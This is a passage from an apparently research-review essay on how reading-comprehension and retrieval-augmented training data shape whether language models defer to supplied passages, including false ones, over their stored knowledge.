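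A model may also need the passage yet hardly understand it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one distracting sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph. In one example, the question is which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague. To build the distracting sentence, a program changed the names and numbers in the question, so that Tesla became Tadakatsu and 1880 became 1881. It then picked a false answer of the same type, Chicago, and combined it with the altered question to form a statement: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the right answer.

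Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4% when the researchers used whichever of up to five such sentences lowered the model's score most. With one sentence chosen at random, the models averaged about 46%, while people dropped only from 92.6% to 89.2%. On four of the models, the average fell to 6.7% when the researchers added a string of ten words tuned to confuse the model, without regard for grammar.

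These models had apparently learned to return a phrase of the right type near words that resembled the question. This method is cruder than repeating what the passage states, but it was enough to score 75% on SQuAD. Since the added sentences didn't contradict the right answer, the experiment measured distraction and didn't test deference. It does weaken the version of the hypothesis in which SQuAD taught models to accept the claims in a passage, because many of the early models had learned to copy from the passage without working out what those claims were.

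When a system searches for its own passages, memory can play a larger part. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) compared the test and training questions of three datasets for such systems. In their version of *Natural Questions*, 63.6% of the test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training data. They checked 1,000 test questions by hand and found that 32.5% had a paraphrase in the training set with the same answer. In the other two datasets, answer overlap was 71.7% and 57.9%, and question overlap was 33.6% and 27.5%.

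They next split three systems' exact-match scores on *Natural Questions* by overlap. Fusion-in-Decoder reads 100 retrieved passages for each question. A version of the language model T5 answers from its weights. The third system looks up the most similar training question and returns its answer.

| System | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 100 passages | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
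| Answers from its weights | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Copies the nearest training answer | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

On test questions that also appeared in the training set, a model given no passages outscored the model that read a hundred of them. Reading passages clearly helped only on new questions, especially those with new answers. A high overall score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model relied on its passages. Each repeated test question had 2.8 duplicates in the training set on average, so a model would be trained on the same question several times and could answer the later copies from memory.

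### False assumptions in real questions

The audits of reading comprehension data assumed that the passages were true. Researchers have looked more carefully for falsehoods in questions. Someone who asks "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" assumes that a linguist invented it, an assumption known as a presupposition. In January 2021, Google's search engine answered that question with "Thomas Edison".

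*Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) analyses unanswerable questions in the *Natural Questions* dataset. Two of the researchers examined 100 questions that began with words like "who" or "when" and that all five annotators had marked as having no answer on the page. In 30 of the 100, the question assumed something the page did not support. One asked for the stock symbol of Mars, the confectionery company, which has none because its shares do not trade publicly. Only six of the 100 were unanswerable because the search had failed to find the right page. Allowing for other forms of question, the researchers estimated that unsupported assumptions account for about 21% of the unanswerable questions in the dataset.

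The dataset gives all of these questions the same "null" label. Kim and colleagues asked five people to compare possible replies to 100 such questions, and the five preferred a reply that named the unsupported assumption to one that only said the question was unanswerable. The dataset could have included the preferred reply, but it instead rewards models for saying only that the question is unanswerable.

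Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found false assumptions in about 25% of 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One person asked how power plants store current, which they don't. By the same definition, fewer than 5% of the questions in *Natural Questions* contain a false assumption. Yu and colleagues say this is probably because Google filtered the questions heavily. Kim and colleagues' figure of 21% is higher partly because they counted only unanswerable questions, and partly because they compared each assumption with a single page, which may not support an assumption even if it is true. Yu and colleagues compared each assumption with what is true in the world.

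Annotators judged the Reddit questions using the reply with the most votes from other users. People who had to search the web instead scored 70.9% at spotting false assumptions, compared with 85.1% for people who saw that reply. (The score is an average of F1 over questions with and without a false assumption.) A classifier given only the question scored 66.9%, and one also given retrieved Wikipedia passages scored 66.3%. The passages didn't help because they seldom contained the correction. In 86% of the cases where the system missed a false assumption, the search had failed to find good enough evidence. False assumptions and false passages thus pose a similar difficulty for a model, because the supplied text may contain nothing that exposes the error.

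The most recent audit found a lower rate. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false assumptions in about 13%. The sample is small, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. Wang and colleagues expect a higher rate in fields such as medicine, where users know less.

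Researchers who concentrate on catching false assumptions risk rejecting true ones. In a test of several methods, those that caught more false assumptions also wrongly corrected more true ones. On a set of questions about cancer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false assumptions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. If 13% of assumptions were false, a checker with these rates would judge about 39% of all assumptions correctly (0.13 × 96% + 0.87 × 31%), while one that accepted everything would judge 87% correctly.

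Conversely, if every passage in a training set were false and every label flagged an error, a model could reach a low loss by objecting to everything. To teach a model when to object, the data need both true and false passages, with no difference in style that identifies the false ones.

### Labels for a faulty question or passage

Few reading comprehension datasets have any label besides an ordinary answer. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists only four with unanswerable questions among the 57 it reviewed (7%): SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. This is probably an undercount, since researchers also cite QuAC, a dataset of conversations about a passage, for questions that the evidence cannot answer. In all four, the unanswerable label means that the supplied text lacks an answer, not that it contains a wrong one.

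*English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021), a larger survey of 60 datasets, found that Wikipedia was by far the most common source of text. Many of the remaining datasets use fiction, such as novels or film plots. Designers working with these sources would seldom meet a false passage, so they may have seen little need for a label that marks false text.

Labeling some questions as having false premises can even strengthen the passage's authority. *NeoQA* (2025) tests models on invented news events, and its false-premise questions contradict the supplied articles. A model succeeds by noticing the contradiction, so the articles are always right. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets on which a model should sometimes decline to answer, for reasons that include false premises, missing details and outdated information.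 They found that further training for step-by-step reasoning made the models of the time worse at declining, by 24% on average.

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides a real example of the flag label. Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 questions with obvious false premises, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?", and explained what was wrong with each. They also made a version of each question with a true premise, changing as little as possible so that a model could not recognise the false-premise questions by their style.

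Before any training on these questions, GPT-3 correctly answered "No" when asked whether tigers lay eggs. Yet it did not use that fact to reject a false premise, and replied that tigers' eggs are larger than chickens' eggs. Hu and colleagues then trained several models on the new questions. After 256 false-premise examples, models with more than a billion weights could tell true premises from false ones over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers mixed in ordinary questions to prevent needless objections, a model identified 86.7% of the false premises and objected to only 1.4% of the ordinary questions.

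The result suggests that a few hundred flag labels can get a model to use knowledge it already has. It may not fully apply to passages, because a false premise about the sun's eyes contradicts common sense, while a passage can be fluent and detailed but wrong about an obscure date.

Some developers deliberately put false passages into training data and give them the opposite label. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes a prompt that has a language model rewrite a passage "MINIMALLY" so that it supports a different answer, for use as question-answering training data. If the label is the new answer, this is the "Taiwan" row of the table above, and every such example trains the model away from telling the truth. The aim is reasonable for a reading exercise, but if nothing in the training prompt marks it as one, the trained model also learns to give a false answer to a plain question.

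A phrase such as "according to the passage" could distinguish the two tasks, but only if the training data include false passages both with and without it. The label would be "Taiwan" for questions with the phrase, and "Germany" or a flag for those without. If all the passages are true, the label is the same with or without the phrase, so training doesn't teach the model to attend to it.

*FutureBench* (2026), a test set, comes close to the design that such training would need. Each question has three news-style passages of matched length. The true passage supports the correct answer, the false one supports a planted answer, and the insufficient one contains neither. Automatic checks enforce these rules. Every version of the instructions uses the same three passages, so any change in a model's answers must come from the instructions and not from differences in how convincing the false passage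 is.

### Passages in instruction collections

Current chat models learn from collections of requests and responses, some of which include the older datasets. For its 2021 FLAN collection, Google rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, including SQuAD. The Allen Institute for AI later reused part of FLAN in its Tulu mixtures. Dolly, a set of about 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees in 2023, includes questions to answer from a supplied Wikipedia passage. When a SQuAD question is rewritten as an instruction, its passage stays just as reliable, so the rewritten examples have the same limitation as the originals.

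Developers have also attached passages to existing responses. *Self-RAG*, a project on models that criticise their own answers, took instruction data and added relevant text, where available, to individual sentences of the response. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) uses 29,000 of these examples to train models to rely on supplied text. A passage chosen for its relevance to a finished response will rarely contradict it, even if the source as a whole contains errors.

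*LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) audited seven public collections of questions about long documents, taking 1,000 examples from each. A language model linked each sentence of a response to the document sentences it drew on, and judged whether each step followed. Two people checked 346 of the examples, and their judgements agreed closely with the model's.

On average, the responses drew on only 12.1% of a document's sections, and when a document was ten times as long, they used only about 40% more evidence. A model trained on this data learns to find a few relevant sentences but seldom has to compare distant parts of a document, so it has few chances to notice when they contradict each other.

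The responses also departed from the documents more often than the hypothesis would suggest. Of the reasoning steps, 23.3% did not follow from the evidence given for them, and only 43.8% of the examples had no such step. In the LongAlpaca collection, 39% of the examples had more than half of their steps unsupported. So training on these responses does not consistently reward staying with the supplied text. But the audit cannot show whether an unsupported step was a mistake or added a true fact from outside the document, and only adding true facts would teach a model to use its own knowledge well.

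Chen and colleagues measured whether responses followed from the documents, but did not check whether the documents were true. The same is true of the earlier audits by Kaushik and Lipton, Jia and Liang, and Lewis and colleagues. The argument about the eleven examples depends on the share of passages that are false, which none of these audits reports.

Chen and colleagues kept the same priorities when they built replacement data. They prompted a model to answer "based on the content of the document", and a checker sent back any response that was incomplete or too poorly supported, with a list of its faults. After up to four attempts, 99.2% of the responses passed, compared with 55.5% of those in the seven older collections. They acknowledge that the checker does not test whether the documents are accurate.

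If the document were the passage about Taiwan, the response "Germany" should fail because nothing in the document supports it, and the checker would request a new answer. Under the method's definitions, a response that first reported the document's claim and then objected to it in a separate sentence could pass. The checker requires a supported sentence that answers the question, and it does not penalise a further sentence with no source in the document. A response that gave "Taiwan" without comment would also pass, so the method allows a response to object to the document's claim but does not encourage it.

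## Retrieval training and the reliability of passages

Reading comprehension datasets provide each question with a passage already matched to it. A system that answers questions from all of Wikipedia has to find its own passages, and some of them are useless. Its model therefore trains on a mix of useful and useless passages, in proportions that depend on the search component. Researchers can change those proportions and measure how much the trained model relies on its passages.

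### The RAG objective

These systems pair a retriever with a reader, the language model that answers the question after reading the passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave RAG its name and trained the two parts together. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, the retriever fetched the five or ten best matches. The reader was BART, a language model with 400 million weights.

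Let x be the question, y the reference answer and z one of the retrieved passages. The probability that the system writes the reference answer is

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

The first factor, p(z|x), is the weight the retriever gives passage z. The retriever computes a vector d(z) for the passage and a vector q(x) for the question, and makes the weight proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)). A passage gets more weight the more closely its vector matches the question's, and the weights of all the retrieved passages add up to one. The second factor, p(y|x, z), is the probability that the reader generates the reference answer given the question and that passage. Training lowers the loss, −log p(y|x), without labels for which passage the system should have retrieved.

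Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, a slightly earlier system built on the same sum, worked out what this does to the weights. A training step raises or lowers the matching score of a passage according to

r(z) = p(z|x) × [p(y|x, z) / p(y|x) − 1]

which is positive only if the reference answer is more likely with that passage than it is on average. Suppose the retriever finds three passages for the question about whom the United States fought in the First World War. The probabilities below are invented.

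| Passage | Retriever's weight | Chance of "Germany" | r(z) if the label is "Germany" | Chance of "Taiwan" | r(z) if the label is "Taiwan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that America fought Germany | 0.5 | 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.02 | −0.46 |
| States that America fought Taiwan | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.25 | 0.80 | +0.62 |
| Describes army uniforms | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.16 |

With the correct label, the false passage loses weight, so the objective favours true passages when the answer depends on them. But the objective depends on the truth only through the label. If an annotator had recorded "Taiwan", the same formula would give the false passage more weight. A passage that named Germany but got everything else about the war wrong would gain as much weight as an accurate one if it made "Germany" equally likely. *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021), which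 applied the method to filling gaps in databases, likewise explains that the retriever learns to favour passages that help generate the correct tokens.

The retriever is also poorly suited to telling a true passage from an altered copy. Lewis and colleagues trained the question vectors but left the passage vectors fixed, and two passages that differ in one name probably have similar vectors.

The reader, for its part, gets little practice at resisting the false passage. If "Germany" is a single token, the slope of the loss with respect to the reader's score for that token, when it reads passage z, is

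−p(z|x) p(y|x, z) [1 − p(y|x, z)] / p(y|x)

For the false passage in the table, the slope is −0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.56, or about −0.05. If the system had retrieved only the false passage, the slope would have been −0.9. The true passage already makes the answer likely, so training does little to make the reader reject the false one.

The finished system followed its passages closely. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 ones. When the copy and the question came from different years, it was right at most 12% of the time. Replacing the collection is an easy way to update the system, but anyone who can edit the collection can insert false facts just as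 easily. Lewis and colleagues concede that Wikipedia, or any other source, "will probably never be entirely factual". The reader still used some of its own knowledge, answering 11.8% of questions correctly on *Natural Questions* when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

A reader can also learn to disregard its passages. Guu and colleagues warn that an untrained retriever fetches unrelated text, which teaches the reader to ignore whatever it receives. The retriever then gets no useful signal and cannot improve. To avoid this, they first trained the retriever to match each sentence with the document it came from.

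### Swapping names in the passage

Longpre and colleagues measured how much a reader model relies on its passages after retrieval training. They fine-tuned T5, a generative language model, on *Natural Questions* with one retrieved passage per question. For the test, a program found answers that were people, dates, numbers, organisations or places and replaced every mention of each one in its gold passage with a different answer of the same type. Human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, so awkward wording may explain some of the model's errors.

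On questions it had answered correctly before the swap, the model rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer, which no longer appeared in the passage, up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on NewsQA did so up to 75% of the time. Longpre and colleagues saw this as the fault to fix, because a model that repeats memorised answers cannot keep up with changing facts.

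Larger models more often gave the original answer instead of the substitute in the altered passage. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights, the memorization ratio (the share of original answers among original and substitute answers) rose from below 15% to at least 50% on training questions and on test questions whose answers had also appeared in training. The ratio was much lower for test questions with new answers. In the main experiment, it was 1.5% for these questions and 27.1% for those with overlapping answers. The model therefore resisted altered passages mostly because of answers it had learned during fine-tuning, and little because of the general knowledge it had gained before.

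Longpre and colleagues also compared versions of the model trained on the retriever's top-ranked passage with versions trained on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often. The worse the training passages, the more often the model later kept its original answers. Training on gold passages nearly eliminated this behavior.

A bad retriever could have this effect in two ways. The model may learn that passages are often unreliable, and it also has to produce the right label without help from the passage, so it memorises more answers. The experiment does not separate the two, and they probably occur together.

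A model that can only copy spans from the passage had, as expected, a negligible memorization ratio. But at least 15% of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly before the substitution. On NewsQA, which it had not seen in training, the share was 27%. In a sample of 40 such answers, 65% were unrelated phrases from the passage. Stored knowledge may have lowered the false name's score, leading the model to pick another phrase, but clumsy substitutions could produce the same errors.

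The most relevant test for uncritical deference used nonsensical substitutions, such as a place instead of a date. When the researchers replaced a date or number with a name, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time, again on training questions and those with overlapping answers. It accepted a substitution more often when the original answer was also a name. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such models may be "inadvertently" partly robust to misinformation.

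This partly contradicts the prediction that trained models will defer even to absurd passages. But the model seldom kept the original answer when the passage gave a new one, and when it rejected a nonsensical substitute, it often invented another answer. One altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and the model answered "the oiled bird" instead of the correct translation, "the crazy chicken".

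Longpre and colleagues then tried to remove the memorization. They added altered passages to the training data, increasing its size by about a quarter, and marked the substituted answers as correct. The memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and from 9.3% to 0.6% on NewsQA. On unaltered passages, exact match rose for unfamiliar questions, from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA and from 32.9% to 40.0% on *Natural Questions* with new answers. It fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, as expected if the model relies less on memorized answers.

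The gains on unfamiliar questions are a good argument for the method. But every added example rewards a false answer to a plain question, so the model probably also became somewhat less resistant to absurd passages.

### Reading a hundred passages

Longpre and colleagues gave the reader model one passage at a time, although many systems read more. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder, which can read 100 passages together. They trained versions of it on different numbers of passages per question. The table shows each version's memorization ratio when it read a single altered passage. TriviaQA is a dataset of quiz questions.

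| Passages per question in training | Answer among them (*Natural Questions*) | Memorization ratio (*Natural Questions*) | Memorization ratio (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 13.3% |

Since every version read one passage in this test, the differences must come from training. (Each version was tested on the questions it could answer, so the rows do not cover exactly the same questions.) With one training passage, a model that only copied would fail on at least 51.5% of the questions in *Natural Questions*, and it could lower its loss considerably by memorising answers. With 100 passages, that minimum falls to 11.3%, and memorising would help much less.

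How often the passages contain the answer does not fully explain how often the model keeps its original answers. On TriviaQA, a single passage contained the answer 67.1% of the time, more often than on *Natural Questions*, yet the model kept its original answers more. Perhaps T5 had already stored more of the quiz answers, which would make it rely less on the passages.

Chen and colleagues found that the reader's learned reliance on passages carried over to datasets it had not seen. Memorization stayed rare as long as the retriever had worked well during training. A developer who trains a reader on a well-kept encyclopedia and then connects it to the open web should therefore expect it to treat web pages much like encyclopedia articles.

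Stored knowledge still had some influence. When Chen and colleagues altered only some of the passages for a question, so that the passages disagreed, the models tended to give the answer that matched what they had learned in training. In that case, a model can use its stored knowledge and still give an answer found in the supplied text.

### Context addiction

The experiments on T5 and Fusion-in-Decoder used models that are now old and small, and the quality of the passages changed along with the retriever. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) controlled passage quality directly in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology.

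Each training question came with eight one-sentence passages written by another language model. In one version of the training data, all eight supported the correct answer. In a second, four did, and the other four came from an unrelated subject. In a third, all eight were irrelevant. The questions and answers were the same in all three versions. One question asked what is most likely to produce symptoms resembling anxiety, and the answer was hyperthyroidism. A relevant passage described an overactive thyroid gland, and an irrelevant one described how firms copy the prices of a dominant competitor.

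The researchers then gave each model new questions with eight supporting passages, eight passages written to lead to a wrong answer, or no passages. Each cell in the table lists accuracy after training with irrelevant passages, then accuracy after training with relevant ones.

| Model size (billions of weights) | No passages in the test | Supporting passages | Conflicting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
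| 0.6 | 28.6% → 23.2% | 47.7% → 73.8% | 25.6% → 8.9% |
| 1.7 | 40.6% → 37.0% | 68.5% → 79.6% | 32.2% → 17.7% |
| 4 | 54.4% → 49.1% | 81.2% → 87.8% | 39.0% → 22.3% |
| 8 | 57.6% → 55.9% | 84.1% → 89.7% | 41.5% → 23.5% |
| 14 | 64.7% → 58.4% | 86.3% → 89.8% | 43.0% → 28.5% |

Training with relevant passages helped when the test passages were good and hurt when they were misleading or absent. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this pattern context addiction. With conflicting passages, accuracy fell by 14 to 18 points at every model size. The loss without passages was smaller, and it was not statistically significant for the 8-billion-parameter model.

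To check whether the models lost accuracy without passages only because the input looked unfamiliar, the researchers put eight irrelevant passages before each test question. The models trained on relevant passages barely improved, and the largest still trailed its counterpart by 7.5 points. These models had apparently learned less about the subjects themselves.

Before any of this training, the 14-billion model scored 63.5% without passages and 36.9% with conflicting ones, so it already deferred to passages a great deal. Training with irrelevant passages raised the score with conflicting passages to 43.0%, and training with relevant ones lowered it to 28.5%. At every size, the untuned model's score with conflicting passages lay between those of the two trained versions. A few hundred examples can evidently weaken the existing habit of deferring if their passages are irrelevant, or strengthen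 it if they are relevant.

The conflicting passages were generated with a prompt for plausible sentences that "subtly steer reasoning" towards a wrong option without naming it, and not all of them were plainly false. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from models being distracted by true but misleading statements rather than accepting false ones.

### Why passages can displace stored knowledge

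Uzunoglu and colleagues explain the pattern with an argument about information. Write W for the model's weights and τ for the task, meaning the facts and rules that determine the right answers. The mutual information I(W; τ) measures how much the weights reveal about the task. For a context of length k and a target loss ρ, define

I_k(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) with which a model can reach an average loss of at most ρ

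Then for any longer context m that includes the shorter one,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

A model with the longer context can ignore the extra text and behave exactly like the model with the shorter one, so it never needs more information in its weights and may need less.

For instance, suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely. A model that sees only the questions has to store 100 bits to get them all right. If passages contain the answers to 60 of the questions, the model needs to store only 40 bits. Without the passages, a model that stored only 40 bits has to guess the other 60 answers.

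The proof shows that such a model is possible, but not that training produces one. A model could learn to read the passages and also memorise their contents. To study what training does, Uzunoglu and colleagues measured the size of the training updates to each layer's attention module, which moves information between words, and to its feed-forward network, which earlier research links to stored facts. With relevant passages, the balance of updates shifted towards attention in all 20 combinations of model size and subject, and the shift was significant in 19.

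They also trained three of the smaller models with relevant passages, allowing only one kind of module to change. Models whose attention modules changed scored 2 to 9 points higher with supporting passages, and 6 to 12 points lower with conflicting ones, than models whose feed-forward networks changed. This is better evidence than the update sizes because it shows that the choice of which modules to train affects how far the model follows a passage.

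Passages do not always displace stored knowledge. In a further experiment, the researchers trained tiny models on artificial tasks with worked examples in the prompt. For operations on strings of bits or letters, models trained with more worked examples depended on them more and were misled more by wrong examples in the test. More examples made no such difference for digit-by-digit arithmetic, and for a simple cipher they had an effect only at the longest length. The dependent models also had smaller gradients during training, which the researchers took as a sign that the examples offered an easier solution. On this interpretation, a model relies on its context only when doing so is easier than learning the rule.

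The same trade-off may arise before a model is trained to answer questions. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20 to 750 million weights to predict the text of long books, varying only how much preceding text the model could see, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on closed-book questions rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. Prediction of ordinary text peaked at about 8,192 tokens. When they filled long windows with short extracts from different books in two of the model sizes, text prediction no longer rose and then fell, so the cause was the related text in the window and not the window's length.

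That result fits the rival explanation that plain text prediction teaches deference, since the earlier pages of a book are a reliable guide to the later ones. But the evidence is indirect, because the closed-book test measures what the models had stored, and nobody gave them a false passage. The largest of these models is also far smaller than any current chat model.

### Trust in proportion to payoff

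Longpre and colleagues worried that models ignore their passages, while Uzunoglu and colleagues worried that models depend on them, but in both studies a model relied on passages more when they had done more to lower its loss during training. T5 learned to fall back on memorised answers when its retriever was poor, and Qwen3 learned to follow its passages when they always supported the right option. The results for Fusion-in-Decoder fit this pattern.

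The disagreement is about what the model will read after training. Longpre and colleagues considered facts that change, where the passage is newer than the model's weights and the model should follow it. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested misleading passages. Whether a model should favor the passage or its weights depends on how often the passages are right in use. The trained model can judge this only from how often passages were right in its training data, unless something in the input shows that the new ones are less reliable.

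These experiments also judged passages by a narrower standard than truth, which was whether they contained or supported the reference answer. Passages that failed were about something else. In the main training runs, no passage made a plausible false claim that the model had to reject. The models could therefore learn how often passages help, but had little chance to learn which ones to believe.

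If models learn to rely on supplied text only as much as it helps them during training, then training on imperfect retrieval should make them less dependent on what they read. Several groups have tried this, mostly for practical reasons.

### Training on irrelevant passages

Models without special training often give wrong answers when the supplied passages don't contain the right one. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) gave chat models the top five passages for each question and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passages held no answer, which was true of 32% of the questions in *Natural Questions*. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 replied "unanswerable" to 2.8% of these questions, answered 1.4% correctly from its weights, and answered 95.8% wrongly. GPT-4o mini declined to answer 44.1% and got 53.9% wrong.

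Some of the wrong answers came straight from the passages. Asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model named Yuval Katzenelson, an Israeli teenager who had won first prize in another competition in 2012. Gemma declined 52.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 28.6% of those the passages did answer, so declining more often did not necessarily show better judgement. Park and Lee did not train the models themselves, so this behaviour must have come from earlier training.

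In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer questions from a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages. The model learned to quote the relevant passage, explain its reasoning and then answer. Some training questions came with one relevant passage, called the gold passage, and four irrelevant ones, called distractors. For other questions, the researchers removed the gold passage but kept the same answer as the label. On those questions, the model could lower its loss only by learning the answer itself.

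A model sometimes learns to read better when some of its training questions lack the gold passage. In tests on three datasets, the best share of training questions with a gold passage ranged from 40% to 100%. Training on gold passages alone gave worse results than training with some distractors. The test questions always came from the same subject area as the training data, where memorised answers are most useful, so the best share could well be higher for questions from other areas.

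*RAFT* also supports the payoff account by showing that a model that never gained from passages in training can make poor use of them later. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on questions and answers alone, then supplied passages in the test. On two datasets that ask for working code based on software documentation, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 42.6% and from 86.6% to 60.3%. On a set of medical questions, it rose from 59.7% to 71.6%. To explain the declines, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model lacked practice in extracting information from text.

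*Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning only on gold passages can make models easier to distract, and that mixing in distracting passages corrects this. Models kept their accuracy on gold passages even when the share of training examples with gold passages fell by half, and on some easier datasets they became completely robust to distraction. A more recent method, *OpenDecoder* (2026), replaces the lower-ranked half of the retrieved passages with partly relevant and irrelevant ones during training, and can shuffle the passages so that the model doesn't learn to rely on whichever comes first.

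These methods teach a model to find the useful passage among useless ones, but the Qwen3 experiment suggests that this does little to help it reject a relevant passage that is false. When half of the training passages were irrelevant, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 30.2% on questions with conflicting passages, barely above its 28.5% when all the training passages were relevant. It was clearly more robust, at 43.0%, only when every training passage was irrelevant. As long as some supplied text contains the answer, a model can lower its loss by finding that text and relying on it.

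By the same reasoning, removing the gold passage is the part of *RAFT* most likely to reduce deference, because it leaves the model with no answer to copy. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, since their distractors contained no information relevant to the answer, true or false.

### Training on false passages

Some researchers have put false passages into the training data and kept the true answer as the label. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) does this for a compressor, a model that summarises the retrieved passages before another model answers. In its experiments, passages with factual errors affected performance more than irrelevant ones did. The training procedure therefore makes at most one of the passages that support the answer false in each example. If there are N supporting passages, each has a probability of 1/(N + 1) of being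 changed, and the probability that none is changed is also 1/(N + 1).

The compressor has to summarise the passages that support the true answer and leave out the false one. This trains it to reject a relevant claim, which training with irrelevant passages does not. But if one of three passages is false and the other two agree, the compressor can succeed by following the majority. This helps with an isolated error, but not when the false passage is the only one on the subject or when several sources repeat the same mistake.

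*Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) describes a wider family of such methods. RetRobust trains a model to give the correct answer despite irrelevant or misleading passages. InstructRAG has the model explain how the correct answer follows from a noisy set of passages, then trains it on those explanations. Both methods use the true answer as the label, so how much a model learns about resisting false passages depends on how many of the noisy passages are false rather than just irrelevant.

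The system in *Don't Pick a Winner* leaves the reader model unchanged and judges reliability in a separate step. It estimates how reliable the supplied text is and how confident the model should be in each of its own stored answers, then chooses between them for each question. If it cannot decide, it shows the user both. When the retrieved fact was wrong, the share of wrong answers without any warning fell from 69.2% to 11.1% for a Qwen model and from 26.4% to 14.1% for a Llama model. The method helps only where the model has its own knowledge to compare with the passage.

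## Training and scoring that count agreement with the passage as success

When a training passage is false, methods such as RetRobust keep the true answer as the label. Longpre and colleagues instead labeled the answer substituted into the passage as correct. Other researchers have since built training methods and tests on that choice because they want a model to follow its passage even when it has learned something different.

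### An order of priority

In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) argue that a model should give priority to a relevant passage, then to its stored knowledge, and last to an irrelevant passage. They call a passage relevant if it logically entails an answer to the question. A false passage can meet this definition, and it then takes priority over the model's stored knowledge.

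Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, trains a model to respect this order. Let M be the model before fine-tuning and M′ the model afterwards. For a question q, a passage c and the answer a that the passage supports, the targets are

M′(c + q) = a, if the passage is relevant

M′(c + q) = M(q), if it is irrelevant

where c + q means that the model receives both texts together. The model also has to state where its answer came from. For the question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the targets would be as follows, provided the model answers "Germany" from memory.

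| Passage | Target |
|---|---|
| States that America fought Germany | Germany (from context) |
| States that America fought Taiwan | Taiwan (from context) |
| Describes army uniforms | Germany (irrelevant context) |
| None | Germany (empty context) |

To make the false passages, Li and colleagues prompted a T5 model to play "a game of writing fake answers". One of the examples in their prompt is this same question, with Somalia as the fake answer. A program then replaced every instance of the real answer in the passage with the fake one. In one resulting passage, the Warsaw Pact countries dissolve their alliance at a meeting in Russia instead of Hungary.

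Some of the irrelevant passages were SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs paired with their unanswerable questions. In SQuAD 2.0, the correct response to these questions is to give no answer, but under the new scheme a model may answer from its training, for example by naming Alexandre Yersin as the discoverer of the plague bacterium, as long as it adds that the passage is irrelevant.

When a passage is irrelevant, the training target is the model's own earlier answer, even if that answer is wrong. The usual practice, which Li and colleagues call noisy fine-tuning, keeps the dataset's answer as the label whether or not the passage supports it. This teaches the model to rely less on what it reads, as with Longpre and colleagues' lower-ranked passages. Training on the model's own answer requires much less change. If the model already gave that answer a probability of 0.6, the loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51, compared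 with 6.91 for an answer it gave a probability of 0.001.

The test paired altered passages with questions that all the pretrained models could answer from memory. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM followed these passages 24 times as often after knowledge-aware fine-tuning as after noisy fine-tuning. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the noisy version must have followed them at most about 4% of the time. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning also made the model six times as good at not copying an answer from an irrelevant SQuAD 2.0 paragraph.

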